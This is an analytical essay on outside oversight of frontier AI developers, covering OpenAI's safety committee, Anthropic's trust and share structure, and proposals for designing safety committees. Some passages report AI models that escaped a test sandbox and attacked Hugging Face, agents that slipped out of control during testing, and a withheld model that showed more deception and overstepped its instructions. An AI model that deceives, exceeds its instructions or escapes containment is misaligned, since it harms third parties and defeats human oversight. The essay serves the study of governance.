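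Boards of listed companies usually dismiss a chief executive after the share price has fallen, so investors already know why. OpenAI was thriving when its board dismissed Altman, and the directors explained very little. An independent review later found that the board had acted within its powers, but without warning the main investors or giving Altman a chance to respond. Better preparation might have won the directors some support, though most of the staff probably still wouldn't have welcomed the decision.

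### Did the directors have accurate information about safety?

According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, caused the dismissal. Toner's account makes the two harder to separate. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, and that the directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that the review had concluded the dismissal was not about the safety or security of OpenAI's products.

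Taylor's reply addresses why the directors acted, but not whether Altman's information was accurate. If directors no longer trust what the chief executive tells them about safety checks, they have also lost their means of overseeing safety.

The argument continued in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had filed two years earlier. He accused OpenAI, Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman testified that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

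### A committee without the chief executive

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Altman left that September, when the committee became what OpenAI called an independent board oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). None of its four members worked for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair, and the others were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

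The company's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, which OpenAI began to release that month, but OpenAI did not say that the review had changed anything.

A year later the committee's powers became part of an agreement with two states. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which would make it easier to raise money. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) records what OpenAI promised in return, and Delaware obtained largely the same commitments.

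Under the agreement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, members may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not investors' profits. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and board committees.

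Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But the agreements made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI must notify California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement. OpenAI's reorganisation gave public officials the chance to protect the committee, whereas DeepMind ended its health panel by reorganising the business.

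### Two gaps in the committee's powers

It is unclear whether every major release needs the committee's approval. The agreement promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. But Stokel-Walker reports that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for judging dangerous capabilities, a group of employees recommends safeguards and then Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe to release.

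If each release needs the committee's approval, management must give the committee enough evidence to approve it, whereas a committee that can only intervene must first discover the problem. The contract would presumably show which arrangement applies, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "safety and security".

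The chair's right to information is also limited, because it covers only what the company shares with its own board about AI safety. If management does not tell that board about an incident, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. The committee may have other ways to demand information, since the agreement also refers to powers the nonprofit's board gave the committee in September 2024, but the document granting those powers is not public either.

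### The two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

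This is the best evidence that outside members have affected OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released more than a dozen models between September 2024 and May 2026, so the committee formally delayed fewer than one in six. That rate is still high compared with other boards. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied departed from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of decisions, though most of those decisions were far less important than releasing an AI model.

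The quoted testimony doesn't identify the two models, the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted. A three-day delay to rerun a test would mean the committee had little influence, while a two-month delay to rebuild the safeguards would be one of the clearest cases in any field of outsiders changing a decision. It would also help to know whether the models OpenAI eventually released differed from those the committee first saw.

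The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A delay that management had strongly opposed would be better evidence of the committee's power.

Kolter had some interest in describing the committee as effective, since he chaired it and his testimony helped OpenAI's defence. But he was under oath, and company records could have contradicted him. His account is also more credible because he had not advertised the delays. The public did not know about them until the trial, so until then they affected releases without helping to legitimise OpenAI's decisions.

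### An incident that did not involve a release

In July 2026, two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI had its most serious known safety failure. Experimental models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The company learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

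The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. But the agreement also has the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which would include how the company tests dangerous models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether management had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If it had, the committee either did not object or objected without success, which would raise doubts about its members' judgement or power. If it had not, the committee lacked information it needed to do its job.

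OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. It also says it paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, and held back certain larger runs until late August while it set stricter security requirements. These are significant delays for a company racing its competitors. But OpenAI's account doesn't show which decisions were management's and which were the committee's.

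In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee was meant to oversee safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards with more isolated test environments and additional monitoring.

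The 2025 agreement requires senior people at the company to be available for quarterly meetings with the attorney general's office. Even so, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, regular meetings did not give a state regulator with subpoena powers the information it wanted. The committee may have better access because its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, but the allegation is a reason to ask for evidence of that access.

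### One model released and another withheld

OpenAI was preparing a powerful new model, Astra, when the Hugging Face incident became public. In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

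OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the critical level. Given the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

Not For Private Gain objects that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, even though OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. The committee exists for this sort of decision, but its role in this one is not public. It may have insisted on the changes, or it may have noticed the gap as late as management did. OpenAI had said in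 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, so the members share some responsibility for its contents.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task.

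The cancellation probably did OpenAI some harm. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that it came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the committee.

It is unclear whether the committee influenced this decision. It could have objected privately and let management make the announcement. Managers could also have withdrawn the model because they expected an objection, which would be anticipatory influence. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month, because California had opened its investigation and reporters were already writing about models that attacked other organisations.

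The simplest explanation is that Jain's team ran the tests and management accepted the result. In that case, OpenAI's employees deserve the credit. The research on banks fits this explanation, since a strong internal risk function was more clearly associated with lower risk than a compulsory board committee was. Management may have listened to Jain's team more readily because a committee could have said no, but nobody has offered evidence of this.

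### Overlapping boards, part-time members and missing staff

Not For Private Gain is by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They campaigned against the restructuring and still call it "a major loss for the public", so they have a reason to find fault. But they also list the commitment on halting releases as one that OpenAI has kept, and call it encouraging that the committee has used its powers.

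The *OpenAI Report Card*, by other critics, assesses the agreement after a year. The main criticisms appear below, beside OpenAI's account or the protections in the agreement.

| Criticism | OpenAI's account, or the agreement's terms |
|---|---|
| Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board | On safety, directors may consider only the mission. Those on both boards receive annual training on their duties |
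| Committee members serve part-time | Company leaders brief the committee, and it has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams |
| The Foundation has no known staff for overseeing the company | The company must supply reasonable staff and resources free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides |

Three of the committee's four original members also sit on the company's board. Kolter, the fourth, does not, and neither does the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee as a fifth member in September 2026. If the original members have all stayed and the committee decides by majority, the three who sit on both boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano whenever they agree.

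These three are legally required to ignore investors' interests when they judge a model's safety, but nobody can check whether they do. At the company's other meetings, they also discuss revenue, competitors and a planned sale of shares to the public. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she says of directors with two roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

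D'Angelo also has a more specific conflict. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. He therefore has a personal interest in a supplier that gains from OpenAI's growth. This is a good reason for him to recuse himself from decisions that could affect the contract. It doesn't show that he would approve an unsafe model, and he was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

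The committee requested both formal delays before Christiano joined, so its overlap with the company's board has not made it powerless. Sitting on both may even help members learn about plans while they can still influence them. The overlap is most likely to matter when a long delay would do serious financial damage, and there is no public record of how the committee has behaved in such a case.

The lack of staff should be easier to fix, because the Foundation's board can demand people from the company, and the board's view prevails if the company refuses. If the committee still has no staff of its own, the board has chosen not to provide any, and nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the company.

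At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Not For Private Gain reports that he indicated it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, his answer suggests the committee gets most of its technical information from the company it oversees.

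This is a more serious weakness than the overlap. Four or five people with other jobs cannot inspect test environments or read thousands of records of what AI agents did. They have to rely on summaries, as the review board at Davis-Besse probably did. Employees on loan from the company would have to criticise managers they will later return to.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, had begun independent assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. It is unclear whether they report to the committee as well as to management. If they do, the committee's members would have another source of information for checking what the company tells them.

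### A new director and an overdue report

The agreement gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this deadline about six weeks early by appointing Christiano on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this satisfied the requirement, "but just barely".

The agreement can be read in more than one way because it refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a current director of the nonprofit, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it in October 2025. On a literal reading, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the number of people on both boards by one. Appointing someone new left all of them in place.

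Christiano is nevertheless a strong choice for a committee that needs to question technical claims. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He left OpenAI long enough ago to pass the New York Stock Exchange's three-year test for former employees.

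Christiano has also tried to limit how far his name reassures people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Because he is so well known for these concerns, his resignation would attract attention, which gives him some power beyond his vote.

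The company also promised "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards its mission. The agreement sets no date, but the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the committee had delayed or halted releases, what staff it had, and what management told it before the Hugging Face incident.

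## Who can overrule management at Anthropic and other AI developers?

OpenAI's safety committee has the right to halt a model. The most powerful outsiders at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have no such right, but they choose most of the directors who oversee management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its sale of shares to the public, describes this arrangement. The company's shares began trading on 19 November.

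### Five kinds of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors who hold management to account. Anthropic has split the power to elect directors among several classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share.

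| Holder | Class | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | F (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters |
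| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The seven co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the 50.1 percent, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a charitable fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 percent, so four founders who together own less than 6 percent of the company can outvote all the other shareholders.

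If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as founders leave.

### When four seats are not a majority

The trust's right to elect four of seven directors gives it a majority only if it fills all four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, before the listing. Jay Kreps, a trust appointee, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. Three of the six remaining directors held seats that the trust fills: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were the two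 Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, he would have decided. The trust had appointed Narasimhan only on 14 April, so its directors held four seats for at most about seven weeks between then and October. While the rule on ties applied, the trust gave up its board majority by leaving a seat empty, though the listing may have changed that rule.

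### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the prospectus. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

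Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic (2026), they consult the company when choosing new members. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks it could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

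Self-election protects trustees from dismissal by a chief executive they have annoyed, but some may still be reluctant to antagonise management if they can move straight into senior jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. Stock exchanges' tests of independence would not detect the incentive of a future job, because they only examine a director's past ones.

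### Who can change or remove the trust

The trustees' power depends on how easily the people they might oppose can take it away. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could do this by amending the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's own lawyers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a database that relies on automated checks, lists a vote of 75 percent as one of two possible routes until November 2025, with the threshold rising to 85 percent afterwards.

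This was the main objection in an early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could act against shareholders' wishes. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

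The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that vote only on limited matters. It also implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust with their 50.1 percent alone. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties.

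Requiring the employees' agreement is a safeguard if they would side with the trust. Many presumably joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and a founder who wanted to abolish the trust would have to persuade them. But employees also own shares, so they would lose money if the trustees' decisions badly damaged the business. In addition to their formal vote, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did after Altman's dismissal.

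According to loops, the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, to which the trust seems to be a party, were still unpublished shortly before the listing. The trust agreement presumably explains how shareholders could dissolve the trust, and it may contain further rules on choosing trustees. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint particular directors. According to the 2023 account by the trust's lawyers, the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, so a trustee might have to defend an unpopular decision in court.

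### Could the trustees stop a release?

If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagreed, they could not forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, so they could first try to persuade him.

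If that failed, they could take the matter to the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three and instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The directors might refuse, since they must judge for themselves what is best for the company and its mission. The trust could then remove them and elect others. The founders might respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust.

This could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. It also requires the trustees to know about the danger in time. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to block important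 decisions. This may refer to the same rule, because advance notice would give the trust's directors a chance to vote against the plan. But a right to be told is much weaker than a veto, particularly when one of the trust's board seats is empty.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, left release decisions to insiders. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

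By 2026 the trust could also request an external review of the company's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. The right to request a review may matter more in practice than the right to elect directors, because it gives the trustees information that management has not prepared. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it increases their real authority without changing their formal authority.

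### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Liddell are the only members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Both are outside directors in seats that the trust fills.

The committee's powers are much less clear. Judging by its name, it reviews the company's safety work and other major risks, but the Reuters report mentions no power to stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer even to the full board on such a decision. Unless a committee charter gives it more power, the committee can only advise management and the board. Its members could vote for a halt as directors, but they have only two of the board's seven votes.

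Two people are also very few for this job, and if they disagree, the committee has no majority. Narasimhan has a large drug company to run, and neither man made his career in AI research. Narasimhan's experience may still be useful, because drug companies must prove to a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. But the members would need technical staff or outside evaluators to check the AI company's test results, and it is not publicly known whether the committee has any of its own.

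Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is allowed to have insiders on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Guo and Masulis found that fully independent nominating committees made boards more willing to dismiss failing chief executives, so her appointment may make Anthropic's board less willing to do so. This matters less than it would at other companies because the trust elects four directors whatever the committee recommends, though the trustees may well ask the committee for names.

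### Has the trust changed anything?

The only decisions publicly known to be the trust's own are its appointments to the board. They show that the trust uses its formal power, but not that the board is different as a result, because the founders or investors might have chosen similar people. Kreps ran a software company, Hastings co-founded one of the largest entertainment companies, Narasimhan runs a drug company and Liddell is a former senior official. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

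An appointee known mainly for work on AI risk would have been better evidence that the trust chooses differently from management. The trust's choices may still be good, because directors who have run large organisations may find it easier to question a chief executive, and they do not depend on Anthropic for their reputations. On Chinese boards, however, independent directors who headed other companies were the least likely to dissent.

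The founders' new voting power might also have tested the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported the plan when the company asked shareholders to approve it. The trust kept its right to elect most directors, with no expiry date. The trustees may have insisted on this, but the founders may equally have wanted it, since a strong trust also protects them from investors who dislike their priorities.

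Another test came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove restrictions on the military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused. If the trustees supported the refusal, they had no reason to overrule management. The episode shows that Anthropic was prepared to lose money to keep its restrictions, but the trustees may have played no part in the decision.

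There seems to be no public case of a trustee or outside director making Anthropic delay a model, change its safety policy or drop a plan. This is only weak evidence that they have no influence, because the trustees meet in private. The public learned of the two formal delays at OpenAI only because the committee's chair testified in court. Managers who have to show their evidence to the trust before a release may also fix problems they expect the trustees to raise.

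The prospectus was unlikely to include examples of outsiders overruling management. A story about them holding back a profitable model might have put off some potential investors. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.

Critics have long complained that Anthropic has never shown that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can act against shareholders' wishes. Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for caution, so it has a reason to publicise an example. It has not offered one since it announced the trust in 2023, which makes it less likely that the trustees have intervened often in major ways. The lack of an example is weak evidence about whether they give quiet advice, or what they would do in a crisis.

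### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers give outsiders less power over releases than OpenAI does, at least on paper. None of the frameworks the four published in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models reserved a seat for an outsider on the body that approves a release. The companies may have changed their procedures since.

| Developer | Who approves a release under the 2025 framework | Outsiders on that body | Who controls the votes at the parent or company |
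|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | None provided for | Google's two founders hold just over half |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | None provided for | No controlling shareholder |
| Meta | A leadership team, after review by staff | None provided for | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority |
| xAI | No approval body specified; designated staff are responsible for particular risks | None provided for | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 |

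Google DeepMind's arrangement is the most elaborate of the four. When a model reaches a capability level the company considers dangerous, staff must write a case that releasing it would be safe, and an internal council must accept the case. This separates the people who want to release the model from those who approve it. But everyone involved works for Google, so a council member who objects is opposing her own employer.

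Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta all have outside directors on their main boards. These directors could question a release and, in principle, dismiss the chief executive over it. They are in the strongest position at Microsoft, where no single shareholder can replace them. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders when directors are elected, so a board that tried to overrule him would risk losing its seats. Even at Microsoft, the directors oversee an enormous business and are unlikely to see the test results for each model unless management shows them.

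Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, has binding power over a different kind of decision. It can order the company to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no say over when Meta releases a major AI model. Delaying a model could cost Meta far more than a wrong decision about a post, which usually costs it very little.

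## How should an AI company's safety committee be designed if its outside members are to have influence?

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, an AI safety committee has to influence decisions in which the company may have a lot of money at stake. Nobody has compared AI safety committees that work under different rules, so the case for any design rests on evidence from other fields, some of which may not apply.

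*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the most detailed published proposal. It defines an ethics board as any body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which would include a safety committee. Schuett and colleagues set out options for everything from appointments to notice of meetings. They argue for and against each option but have no data on results, and they seldom recommend one for every company. They expect such a board to be only an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates existing checks.

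### Who appoints and removes members

Insiders should not control who joins the committee or who stays on it. American companies became more willing to dismiss failing chief executives after listing rules made their nominating committees fully independent, and committee members in Britain and China seemed to try to please whoever could reappoint them. This evidence should apply fairly well to AI companies, because people there also have careers to think about.

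It is harder to say who should choose the members instead. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee will often be the best way to appoint the first members. They also think a board is more independent if its members then choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. But a committee with poor judgement can keep recruiting people who share it, and nobody outside can vote them out. A government could appoint members, as the Chancellor does at the Bank of England, but governments also buy AI. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight. Splitting the appointments between a public body and the existing members would limit both problems but would be slower.

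Customers can also have a conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer wants a reliable product but may also want the new model early.

A safety committee needs rules for removing members. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a specific reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and would never allow members to be removed for the substance of their decisions. But a company can get round such rules if it can simply close the committee, as Google closed its advisory council. The committee therefore also needs protection that the company can't quietly change, such as OpenAI's agreement with California. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that its committee's rights would survive a sale of shares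 to the public.

### How many votes outsiders need

Outsiders need a majority if their votes are to matter, because a united majority of insiders can outvote them. This is easy to write into a charter, and OpenAI's committee already consists entirely of outsiders. But an outside majority doesn't achieve much by itself, as Australia's old interest-rate board showed.

A committee without insiders also loses their knowledge, but it can recover most of it by inviting them to meetings without giving them a vote. For example, Schuett and colleagues suggest asking someone from the technical safety team to help interpret an outside audit.

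They also warn that a high quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present) can bias a board towards inaction. On a committee that must approve each release, this bias favours caution, because a model stays unreleased until the committee acts. Management then has a reason to keep the seats filled. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trust's directors lost their majority because a board seat was empty.

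### Approval, or a chance to object

Each release can require the committee's approval, or the committee can have only a right to object. The choice matters when members are uncertain. Suppose that on a committee of five, two members support a release, two oppose it and one abstains because she can't tell whether the model is safe. The release is blocked if it needs three votes in favour, but goes ahead if three objections are needed to stop it.

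Required approval is also the only arrangement in which Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal keeps some influence, because she can refuse to approve anything until she gets evidence she can verify. This rule achieves almost nothing if members approve whatever they have no particular reason to reject. American ethics boards have the power to refuse approval, but there is still no good evidence that their outside members change which studies go ahead.

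A serious argument against requiring the committee's approval is that it could blur the company's own responsibility for safety. Britain's nuclear regulator insists that safety committees only advise, so that the operator remains clearly responsible. Schuett and colleagues also worry that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it. An AI company could reduce this danger by making a named executive certify each model's safety before the committee sees it. On balance, required approval seems worth the risk, because no regulator routinely inspects an AI company's tests as a nuclear regulator inspects a plant.

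The charter must also define a release broadly. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no release was planned. Approval should therefore cover wide internal use of a new model, and any test in which a model with dangerous skills might reach the internet. This would mean more meetings, some at short notice. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

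Some companies will refuse to let a committee make the final decision. Schuett and colleagues mention a compromise in which the company's directors can override the ethics board, but only with at least as large a majority as the board had. Suppose a committee of five blocks a release by 4–1, or 80 percent. Seven directors would need six votes to override it, because five votes are only 71 percent. After a 3–2 decision, five votes would be enough. This rule would give the committee's members a reason to resolve disagreements before voting.

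### Staff and direct access

Outside members' access to information is probably the most important design choice. Outside directors seem to have helped companies only where they could easily learn about the business. AI companies are hard for outsiders to understand, so this finding should matter more for them than for a typical listed company.

Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can mislead its board without lying, by overemphasising good results, sending documents late or hiding important points in long reports. They recommend combining several sources of information, including a few trusted employees, and cross-checking anything important. They expect the most objective information to come from outside auditors and from internal audit, the employees whose job is to test whether the company's controls work. Drawing on Schuett's separate work, they argue that internal audit can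 be an independent ally for part-time directors who otherwise depend on management. Where a company already has internal audit, they think an ethics board would add little by reviewing the company's risk management again. A safety committee could therefore gain a lot by having the auditors report to it.

Incident reports should reach the committee automatically. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which the company patched before resuming cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A rule requiring the company to report any unexplained activity to the committee's staff would have given them two chances to ask questions before the attack became public. They might have given the same advice as OpenAI's employees,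 but they would not have been responsible for keeping the tests on schedule.

Budgets for such work vary widely. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board has had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta pays through a trust several years in advance so that it can't easily use the money as leverage. OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras is worth a thousand times that annual budget. The security risk may matter more than the expense, because everyone who sees a dangerous model's test results could leak them.

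The committee could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues find this promising but warn that it could easily make matters worse. Employees would have to trust the committee, and at least one member would need experience handling such cases.

### Terms and expertise

A single fixed term removes the incentive to please whoever controls reappointment. The evidence for this is modest, because neither the Chinese nor the British findings on reappointment held up in every test. A short term would waste experience, because the Bank of England's external members took about a year to start voting differently from insiders. A single five-year term, with one of the five members leaving each year, would be a reasonable compromise.

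However, five years is a long time in AI. Someone appointed for technical knowledge in late 2021 would have joined a year before ChatGPT appeared. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of the board's own members recommends renewals. A renewable term does less harm if insiders have no say in reappointment. Members on either kind of term may still hope for a job at the company, so the charter should also bar them from working there for a couple of years after they leave the committee.

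The evidence on expertise is mixed. Australia's outside members had too little of it, while at American banks it was associated with more risk-taking in one study and fewer bad loans in another. The effect seems to depend on whether the experts gain from taking the risk. AI safety committees may struggle to find experts who don't, because many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that make them.

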